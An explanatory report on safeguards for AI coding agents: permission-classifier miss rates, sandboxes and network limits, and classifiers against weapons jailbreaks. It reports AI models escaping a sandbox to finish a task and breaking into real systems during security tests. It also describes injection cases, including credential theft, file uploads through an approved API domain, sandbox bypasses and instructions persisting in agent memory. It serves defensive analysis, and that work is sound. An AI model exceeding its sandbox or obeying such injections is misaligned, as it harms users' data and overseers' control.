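In a later test that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with auto mode on. But auto mode had almost nothing to stop, because the average success rate with permission checks off was only 0.09%, or less than one success in 720 attempts. The test also did not include runs with either layer alone, so it does not show how the layers combine. Measuring that would require attacks that often succeed against the unprotected agent, tried with the probe alone, the classifier alone and both together.

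## One permission classifier, several tests: why the miss rate varies

Anthropic reported a 17% miss rate for auto mode's action classifier, based on 52 actions by its own employees' agents. Other tests of auto mode have produced figures from zero to 81%, partly because some contain much harder cases and partly because they count different things.

Two of the tests come from university researchers. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent deliberately ambiguous requests. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two sets of tasks, one of which hides harmful code in a tool that the user asks the agent to run. Anthropic published three more tests in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions. Trajectory Labs, another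 outside company, tried prompt injections. A research vendor compared the classifier with human testers.

| What the test contained | Who ran it | Sample | Result with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions by employees' agents | Anthropic | 52 actions | 17% missed |
| Ambiguous requests, all unsafe actions | Ji and colleagues | 142 actions | 81.0% missed |
| Ambiguous requests, only the unsafe actions that reached the classifier | Ji and colleagues | 91 actions | 70.3% missed |
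| Development requests that are easy to carry out harmfully | Wu and colleagues | up to 682 tasks | 14.8% of tasks ended in harm |
| Harm hidden in a tool the user asked for | Wu and colleagues | 102 tasks | 62.7% of tasks ended in harm |
| Synthetic attacks in real coding sessions | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | not published | 12% missed, then 7% after changes |
| Indirect prompt injections | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | 720 attempts | none succeeded |
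| Clearly dangerous commands | a research vendor, for Anthropic | 1,053 commands | 11% missed |

Only the rows marked "missed" give miss rates. The other rows count final outcomes, which also depend on whether the agent proposed the harmful action.

### Ambiguous requests in AmPermBench

Ji and colleagues built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests from DevOps, the work of deploying and running software. The requests cover four tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each task has 32 versions, which vary in how explicit the request is, how many items it could match and whether it concerns a low-risk or a production system. One version asks the agent to cancel the user's stale job for a particular ticket. The cluster also holds jobs with very similar names that the agent must leave alone. Every request comes with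 a list of the items the agent may change and a list of those it must preserve.

In April 2026, Ji and colleagues ran these requests through Claude Code in auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 were unsafe because they affected items outside the permitted list. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval about 74% to 87%).

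| Route | Unsafe, allowed | Unsafe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Safe, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the classifier | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 |
| Exempt file edits | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 |

The 51 unsafe file edits are unscreened items, because auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder. Ji and colleagues found from the debug logs that the classifier had not run for any of them. In AmPermBench, the project folder also contained records of the cluster's jobs and stored files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the file's record instead, and the benchmark counted that as a deletion. Forty-nine of the 51 edits came from the stored-files chore.

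This part of the result depends heavily on how the benchmark is built. Editing a local record would not normally delete anything from a company's cloud storage. But some projects keep live configuration in ordinary files, where an edit can do damage as soon as another program reads it. The exemption is reasonable for source code but much less so for those files.

Sending the file edits to the classifier would have helped only a little. It missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it received (70.3%) and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. At the same miss rate, it would have let through about 36 of the 51 edits.

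The likely reason for the 70.3% is that the classifier doesn't receive tool outputs. Without them, a command that deletes a colleague's branch looks routine. The miss rate was 94.4% for requests that named a single item and 77.6% for the broadest requests, where the classifier was more likely to block a command that listed several items. Ji and colleagues caution that the mix of chores explains part of this difference. On production systems, the classifier was stricter but not much more accurate. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

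A language model, Claude Opus, decided which actions counted as unsafe. It received the whole conversation, the lists of permitted and protected items, and the action. A person independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with Opus on 44. According to Ji and colleagues, reversing the six disputed labels would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. But those six come from a sample of 50, and at the same rate of disagreement, about 30 of all 253 labels would be in dispute. Even if all 30 were harmless actions that Opus had wrongly counted as misses, auto mode would still have missed 85 of 112 unsafe actions, or 76%, so labelling errors can't explain the difference from 17%.

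The choice of cases can explain why the miss rate varies. AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden items side by side, and Ji and colleagues call it a stress test that should not be compared directly with Anthropic's figure. Neither number is the miss rate for ordinary work. Auto mode added little in the stress test. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 with no permission checks. Each request ran only once in each mode, so the difference of four tasks could be chance.

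### The same command with different effects

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of the lack of evidence more directly. They built 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also deletes or overwrites a file. In one, the user asks the agent to deploy a project by running a supplied program, and the program also replaces a source file with a one-line comment. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but harmless tool code.

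Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the corresponding command in 3.9% of their safe twins, so its blocks did not distinguish dangerous tasks from safe ones.

Wu and colleagues propose an alternative called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, lists the effects and has a language model decide whether to keep them. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the twins. When the same model decided without the list of effects, it blocked 61.8% of the twins. The researchers designed both Caper and the 102 tasks, none of which includes an attacker who tries to hide from the trial run, so the 84.3% may not hold elsewhere. The comparison with and without the list is still good evidence that the approver needed more information rather than more strictness.

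Their other set of tasks, from the SABER benchmark, is more varied. Some tasks contain planted instructions, some invite the agent to make a mistake, and in others the user asks for something that the project's files show to be dangerous. With auto mode, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for the same agent model with no approval step. But the runs with no approval step used a simpler agent program than Claude Code, which may account for some of the difference.

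In both sets, Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier's usual model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. Their figures therefore reflect auto mode's rules and inputs more than the performance of Anthropic's product. The substitution matters less for the twins, because even a better model could not tell them apart if nothing in its input distinguished them.

### Synthetic attacks before and after a repair

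Giving the classifier more information did help in Apollo Research's two-week pilot test. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and sent Anthropic the successful ones, along with recommendations. Anthropic then revised the classifier, mainly by adding context such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on the original attacks and on a held-out set that Anthropic never received. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

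The held-out set is better evidence because Anthropic could not adjust the classifier to fit it. On that set, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic doesn't give the miss rate for this set. If it also started at 12%, the new rate would be about 7.8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%), so most of the improvement would carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

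Anthropic's post does not give the number of attacks or the false-positive rate after the changes. The missing false-positive rate is the more serious omission, because a classifier that blocked more of everything would also miss fewer attacks. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. They may also have been easier to recognise than a case where the request names the right ticket but the agent picks the wrong job.

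Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the company's own short account, gives no miss rates but describes choices that affect them. One is whether to block a risky change when the agent makes it or only when the agent runs or publishes it. Waiting avoids interrupting harmless edits but leaves fewer chances to intervene, and in AmPermBench the edit itself caused the harm. Another choice is what counts as a user's authorisation during a task that runs for hours or days. Anthropic's classifier had already misjudged consent in much shorter exchanges.

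### Injections that mostly fail anyway

Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which text was planted to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking data or committing fraud. In auto mode, it tested Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but according to Anthropic, only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks off. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that average works out to two successes in 2,160. At that rate, a model with no classifier would resist all 720 attempts about half the time.

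The test was more informative about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, because many attacks succeeded when it had full access. Running GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex followed 19.03% of the attacks in that mode and 5.83% with its own automatic reviewer on, or about 137 and 42 of 720 attempts. The reviewed mode stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that succeeded with full access, although the two modes may also differ in other restrictions.

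Injections may still work on Claude Code despite the result of zero in 720. The test covered 72 distinct scenarios, each attempted ten times. The attackers had also optimised their text against an older model, Opus 4.7, and used it unchanged on every model in the results, whereas someone attacking the current product can keep adjusting. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he claimed worked 80% of the time.

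### Human approval behind the classifier

A cautious user might also want to approve every command, to catch what the classifier misses. Anthropic's study with human testers provides a way to estimate how much that would help.

The vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The vendor also tested auto mode on the same commands.

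Anthropic reports that the testers caught 143 of the commands and auto mode caught 937. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other cells of the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

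The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 it missed. They caught six, or 5%. A gap this large would be unlikely by chance if the 1,053 cases were independent, but Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used, so they may not be. If a few commands account for most of the 116 misses, there is weaker evidence that the testers and the classifier tend to miss the same commands.

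The overlap probably arose because some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the classifier. Tester fatigue doesn't explain it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's block rate stayed the same throughout, so its misses did not cluster late in the sessions, when testers were tired.

Requiring human approval for every command in addition to auto mode would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110, or from 11.0% to 10.4% of the dangerous commands, but someone would have had to answer every prompt. Human approval is a weak control because people approve 86% of dangerous commands. Even if their errors were independent of the classifier's, the two checks together would have missed about 100. Adding the classifier to human approval has a far larger effect, cutting the misses from 910 to 110.

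In practice, human approval is weaker still, because many users switch it off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks disabled, and that 62% of users have either disabled the checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command.

The study provides less evidence about careful review. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer who knows which database holds customer records might notice a threat to it that a stranger would miss. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more attentive than a developer doing ordinary work. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study did not test whether people are better than the classifier at recognising what they have authorised. One would expect users to be better at this,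 since they know what their requests meant.

People may also do better when they have fewer decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A user can reject a plan because it is poorly designed rather than dangerous, so the 39% is not a catch rate, but it does suggest that people read plans. A fixed rule that asks the user only about certain actions, such as any change to a production database, would keep the number of prompts low without relying on the classifier to flag anything. The study tested only routine prompts, so it is not evidence for or against Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes infrastructure changes by hand.

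Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, paid for the study and published the result in its announcement of the new default, where it reported that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. The gap between 143 and 937 is too large for small design choices to explain, but the size of the overlap is less certain. An independent study of developers in their own projects would be the most useful way to check the overlap.

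### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use from May to June 2026, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A language model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

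These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful, and that the systems flagged all six. If they also flagged 89 harmless sessions in manual mode and 244 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the risk per session was identical. Anthropic does not report how many sessions each mode had or how many were flagged, so readers can't rule this out. Both shares also leave out harmful sessions that the systems failed to flag.

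Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who chose auto mode may have had different projects or habits. Later data would have the reverse problem, because by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The people still approving commands by hand would mostly be those who had switched back, and they are probably more careful than average.

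## Anthropic's sandboxes and network limits: attacks a classifier has no reason to flag

A classifier that compares an agent's actions with the user's request offers little protection when someone has tricked the user into requesting the harmful action. Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a case. It also describes a leak from Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent, and the barriers Anthropic builds around its agents.

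The post separates controls on what a model tends to do from controls on what it can reach. Training, classifiers and the developer's standing instructions only influence its behaviour, so they are probabilistic defences in Microsoft's sense. Controls on what it can reach limit which files an agent can open and which servers it can contact. If a password never enters the agent's environment, the agent cannot send it out, whether an attacker, a careless user or the model's own error led it to try.

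Anthropic uses these limits to cap the damage a single failure can do, which it calls the blast radius. It argues that better training and safeguards have made failures rarer, but that a failure could now do more damage because agents are more capable and have more access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that level of access is now routine. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but find more ways around restrictions, and Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

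### Three ways to contain an agent

On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so the direct damage is mostly limited to what the user brought into the session. If the isolation failed, the code could threaten Anthropic's own systems or other customers' data. The container's drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and can't work on the user's local files.

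Claude Code needs those files, so it runs on the developer's machine. Its sandbox uses operating system restrictions that let shell commands read files but write only inside the project folder, with no network access by default. Because commands within these limits rarely need approval, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The agent can still damage the project's code, and it can leak anything it can read if the user opens a network connection.

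According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox restricts only shell commands. Claude Code's own file tools, its hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) and MCP servers (which connect the agent to other software) run directly on the computer. A developer can restrict these too by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge shell commands. It therefore runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can access a folder the user chooses and a settings folder, while the user's credentials stay outside it. The agent can still alter, delete or leak files in the chosen folder, and any connectors the user adds expand what it can access. Sharing the folder as read-only prevents changes and deletions but not leaks.

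At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the software that runs the agent out of the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. It also moved locally installed MCP servers out, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. The virtual machine no longer isolates those servers, so a company's administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

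### Credentials sent at the user's request

In the February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and the prompt looked like routine setup work. One step in the prompt told Claude to read the employee's credentials for Amazon's cloud service and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The 95% interval for that rate is about 80% to 99.9%, but it applies only to this prompt, because every run used it.

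The attack was a direct injection, but the victim typed it. A scanner of tool outputs would never have received it. A detector that looks for departures from the user's wishes would not have flagged the theft, which is outside its scope because the instruction was in the user's own message.

Anthropic concludes that only controls on the environment work in this situation. That is slightly too strong, because a classifier can also judge an action regardless of who requested it. One example is auto mode's rule against data theft, which applies even if the user consents. However, this rule would only make the attack less likely to succeed.

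Either of two environmental controls would have stopped the theft, no matter who gave Claude the instruction. A network block on unapproved servers would have prevented Claude from sending the credentials, even after it had read them. A file boundary that kept the credentials out of the agent's environment would have prevented Claude from reading them at all.

Claude Code's default sandbox restricts network access but lets commands read files outside the project. Blocking those reads would protect the credentials even if data could leave through an approved server. Some agents need credentials, for example to update a cloud service. Cowork gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session, which is safer than sharing the user's own credentials.

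After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack, so the same text could reach them as an indirect injection. The staff added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up, though this could not prevent an injection.

### Files sent to an approved domain

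Most network limits have exceptions that an attacker can use. Cowork needs Anthropic's API, the service through which software uses Claude, so its allowlist of approved domains included the API's address. In the incident Anthropic describes, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used that key to upload other files from the folder. A proxy, a program that relays and checks network traffic, allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist. The files went to the attacker's account because the key identified that account.

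Anthropic does not name the outsiders who reported this, but the details match *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which the security company PromptArmor published in January 2026, two days after Cowork's launch. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user did not have to approve any step of the theft. According to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had already found the weakness in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it. At Cowork's launch, Anthropic had advised users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate an injection. PromptArmor objected that this was unreasonable for a product meant for people without technical training.

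The allowlist failed because it checked where data was going but not whose account would receive it. Approving the API's domain allowed everything the API could do, including uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as granting access to every function available through it. Copilot's browser policy had a similar gap in EchoLeak, where an approved Microsoft service passed data to an outside server.

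To fix the leak, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts API requests only if they carry the token issued for that session. The proxy rejects an attacker's key, so code in the virtual machine can no longer upload files to the attacker's account that way. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address. Anthropic put this check in the virtual machine because its servers cannot tell a Cowork request from any other customer's request.

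The fix covers only Anthropic's API. If an administrator also approves a file-sharing site where anyone can open an account, an injection could supply the attacker's login for that site. The original problem would then return unless another control checked the account.

Anthropic says that in both incidents the model's own defences had nothing anomalous to catch. This is more convincing for the credential exercise than for Cowork. In Cowork, the later network request looked normal, but an injection detector should recognise hidden instructions in a file, and a good one might have flagged them before Claude acted.

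### Gaps in the limits themselves

In Anthropic's experience, the failures have been in its own additions rather than in widely used isolation software, probably because attackers and researchers have tested the standard components for years. In Cowork, for example, the virtual machine worked as designed, but the custom allowlist proxy let the files out.

Claude Code's network sandbox also relies on a custom proxy. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two flaws in it. The first caused a setting meant to block all outbound traffic to allow all of it, until Anthropic fixed the flaw in November 2025. The second let the proxy approve one server name while the operating system connected to a different server. Aonan Guan, who reported the second flaw, says it was present from the sandbox's general release in October 2025. Anthropic says it shipped a fix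 on 31 March 2026, before Guan's report. Guan also complained that affected users had no way to know their sandbox was effectively off.

Every attack that uses such a flaw may succeed, as with the gaps in Copilot's link filter. An operator unaware of the flaw may also give an agent more freedom than it would otherwise have.

Changing a standard component can create the same kind of gap. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Forever Security found weaknesses in the built-in browsers of five AI coding tools, including Claude Desktop. The tools' makers had relaxed ordinary browser protections so the AI could preview local projects or read web pages. In three of the tools, opening one malicious local file could expose the rest of the disk.

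A related flaw in the preview pane of Claude Code Desktop got past three protective layers, according to Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*. The software handled large files differently and did not apply the expected rule against running scripts to them. Researchers at Noma Labs also found a way around Anthropic's first fix, and the company then released a more complete one.

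A limit can also take effect too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code from a project before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could include a command to run. Claude Code now waits to read them until the user has agreed to trust the folder.

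Sometimes the network limit is missing. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during security tests. Mondaq's *The Containment Failure We Warned About Just Happened Again* attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, over whether the test environment had internet access. The models had been told it did not. An operator can catch this mistake before a test by attempting a connection that the environment should block.

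SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes how researchers at Armadin took full control of Cowork's virtual machine on Windows and removed its network limits. Anthropic does not consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer. That position is reasonable for prompt injection, since planted text alone does not give an attacker that access. But Cowork's network limits would offer little protection to a company whose employee has installed malware.

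### What security software and logs can miss

Isolating Claude from the rest of the computer also hides its activity from a company's security team. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs and files on employees' computers. This software can detect that Cowork's virtual machine is running but can't inspect what happens inside it.

Anthropic lets administrators export event logs from Cowork, but acknowledges that reading them afterwards is no substitute for live monitoring. Reviewing the logs after an attack is too late to stop a file from being stolen.

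The logs may not reveal the theft either, because after an injection misdirects an agent, they may show only a successful, authorised API call. In the Cowork leak, the destination was approved and the upload was a normal function of the API, so the log would look like ordinary use unless it also identified the account that received the file. The credential theft would probably be easier to find in a network log, because the data went to an outside server, but an investigator would still need a reason to look.

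For this reason, Anthropic prefers to inspect tool outputs before the agent reads them, even when the tool is trusted and despite the added delay. This inspection can catch evidence that the later API call does not contain.

### Injections that outlast a session

A missed injection can do harm long after the agent first reads it. Agents increasingly keep information between sessions in memory features, instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled tasks. If an injection makes the agent save the attacker's instructions there, the agent may reload them each time it starts, so an instruction that fails in one session may work in a later one. Closing the session or deleting the email that carried the injection does not remove the saved copy.

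The saved copy of the injection may also bypass the detector that missed the original, because a scanner that reads only tool outputs will not screen text that the software loads directly from memory. In Claude Code, text saved in CLAUDE.md would also reach the action classifier.

Anthropic expects classifiers that run at session startup to become more common. These would cover the unchecked route, but a detector that missed an attack once would probably miss it again in the same text. Requiring the user to approve changes to standing instructions would be an always-on control, though it would interrupt legitimate updates.

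Saved data can also weaken a sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a flaw in older versions of Claude Code, which did not properly protect a settings file if the file was missing at startup. Code inside the sandbox could create the file, and its contents could take effect outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code started. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2.

### One attempt and one hundred

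A prompt injection that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can be much more likely to succeed when an attacker keeps trying. Anthropic reports that prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, while the chance that at least one of 100 adaptive attempts succeeded was 5–6%. The figures come from a benchmark run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses.

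If each attempt had exactly a 0.1% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ = about 9.5%

The reported 5–6% is lower but still compatible with independent attempts, because the single-attempt rate is rounded. Any rate from 0.05% to 0.15% rounds to about 0.1%, and independent attempts at those rates would give 4.9% to 13.9%. A true rate of 0.055%, for example, would give 5.4%.

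They are also compatible with strong dependence. The benchmark has 19 scenarios. Suppose attacks could never succeed in 18 of them, and each attempt in the remaining one had a 1.9% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt would still be 0.1%, but the average after 100 attempts would be only 4.5%, because more attempts would not help in the 18 scenarios where attacks never succeed.

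An attacker who learns from failures may have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so one fixed success rate cannot describe the whole series. It is also unclear how much the attacks were adapted to Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's system card for the later Opus 4.8, a report on the model's safety tests, Gray Swan drew the attacks from a pool that human attackers had refined against various models, choosing ones that had worked on several of them. The card describes the benchmark as largely saturated, with noisy results at such low success rates.

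The same system card includes a harder test with an automated attacker in 40 coding scenarios. The table gives the test's results for Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate.

| Protection | Success on one attempt | At least one success in 200 attempts | Expected in 200 if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
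| Model alone | 2.34% | 60.0% | 99% |
| Model with added safeguards | 0.43% | 25.0% | 58% |

Rounding cannot explain these gaps, and adaptation would normally raise the measured rate. The gaps most likely arise because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The safeguards, which include injection detectors, reduced single-attempt success by 82% but success within 200 attempts by only 58%.

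The system card notes that a single injection on a public web page can affect any agent that reads it, so an attacker may not need to target one person 200 times. At a 0.1% success rate, if 10,000 agents read the page, the injection would hijack about ten of them on average, whether or not their failures were independent. The files and servers each agent could reach would determine what the attacker could take.

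## Classifiers for weapons-related requests: what can follow a missed answer

Limits on a model's spending and its access to files and servers cannot help when the harm is the information in its answer. If a chatbot explains how to make a chemical weapon, the user has the explanation as soon as it appears. The attacker here is the user, who usually needs a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model answer a request its safeguards should refuse.

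Anthropic and OpenAI both run classifiers meant to block such answers before the user receives them. Anthropic calls its system Constitutional Classifiers and has published two generations of it.

### Written rules and separate classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, which starts from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that define harmful and permitted content. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The researchers used the rules to generate synthetic training examples, then added altered versions of them and a large pool of harmless text to keep false positives down. When a new threat appears, they can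 change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real ones.

The first generation had one classifier that read only the user's request and another that read only the answer and could stop it while the model was still writing. According to Anthropic, together they cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute use by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

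Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes two tests with human attackers (red-teamers). In the first, 405 invited red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to most of the target questions. The second was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. At least 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Both tests used earlier classifiers. The ones Anthropic deployed in 2025 were smaller and set to refuse fewer harmless requests.

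### Joint reading, probes and escalation

Some harmful answers look harmless to a classifier that isn't given the request. As with auto mode's action classifier, these misses came from missing evidence, not from the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then rechecks the whole exchange as the answer grows.

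The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. To reduce the cost, the researchers put a cheaper first stage in front of it, which reads every exchange and escalates only the suspicious ones. In the final version, that first stage is a linear probe, the type of simple classifier that Fomin trained, on the main model's hidden states, also called activations. At each token (a word or part of a word), the probe multiplies the activations *a* by learned weights *w* and adds a constant *b*:

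probe score = w · a + b

The main model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little work. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model the paper uses as an example, a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

Training the probe was harder than running it, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to score unfinished ones. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training would push the probe towards giving that paragraph a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token in the training loss in proportion to the exponential of its score. Tokens that the probe scored as harmless therefore had almost no effect on the loss, while a confident false alarm added a large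 penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a flag.

When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, built from the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which records decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the stronger classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so it is not a false-positive rate, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries.

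The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
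| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system clearly uses much less compute. The refusal rate improved less than Anthropic's headline comparison suggests, because the 0.38% figure comes from the original 2025 system. The final system refuses about a third fewer queries than the newer implementation of that design in the first row, but slightly more than either of the two systems in between.

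The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If the discoveries were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The systems tested also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half detail against the final system. Bounty participants found none against the third system either, but experts working outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

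### A miss by the probe

The probe checks every exchange, but the stronger classifier, like the second stage in auto mode, runs only on exchanges that have been flagged, so it cannot correct the probe's misses.

On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the scores from the probe and the stronger classifier were less similar than those from two ordinary classifiers, and averaging them stopped more attacks than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights for the average on the same test data, which makes the result look better, though equal weights worked almost as well. In deployment, this benefit applies only to exchanges that the probe escalates. But the probe's threshold can be low, because an unnecessary escalation uses some computing time and does not by itself cause a refusal.

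The probe keeps scoring as the model writes, so if it misses a harmful answer at the start but its score rises later, the system can still escalate the exchange and stop the answer. If the score never rises, the main remaining barrier before the user gets the full answer is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. That training applies to every exchange, but jailbreaks are designed to defeat it.

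### One answer and a long series

Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks, which work across most questions in a domain. Its 2025 report assumes that someone without expert knowledge would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to develop a weapon. One missed answer would help such a person only a little, but a reusable method could let them keep getting advice.

Suppose a project needs 30 answers and the classifier catches 80% of harmful requests, with independent errors. On the first attempt at each question, the user would get about six answers and cause about 24 flags. With a universal jailbreak that gets past the classifier 95% of the time, the user would get 28 or 29 answers and cause only one or two flags, so they would also be harder to notice.

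Jailbreaks can also make answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two methods on Claude Opus 4 and found that its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. On seven of the eight questions in the public challenge, the successful answers contained less of the expected detail than an unguarded model's answers. But the red-teamers moved on as soon as an answer passed, so this comparison may understate how much detail they could have obtained. The gap between the two methods also suggests that an attacker could find one that reduces answer quality less.

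The assumption that someone would need a long series of answers could be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might obtain a useful plan in a short time and carry it out without further help. A single answer could also matter more to an expert who lacks only one step. The classifiers are meant to block these requests too, but a low rate of universal jailbreaks is poor evidence that they do, because it leaves out methods that work on only a few questions.

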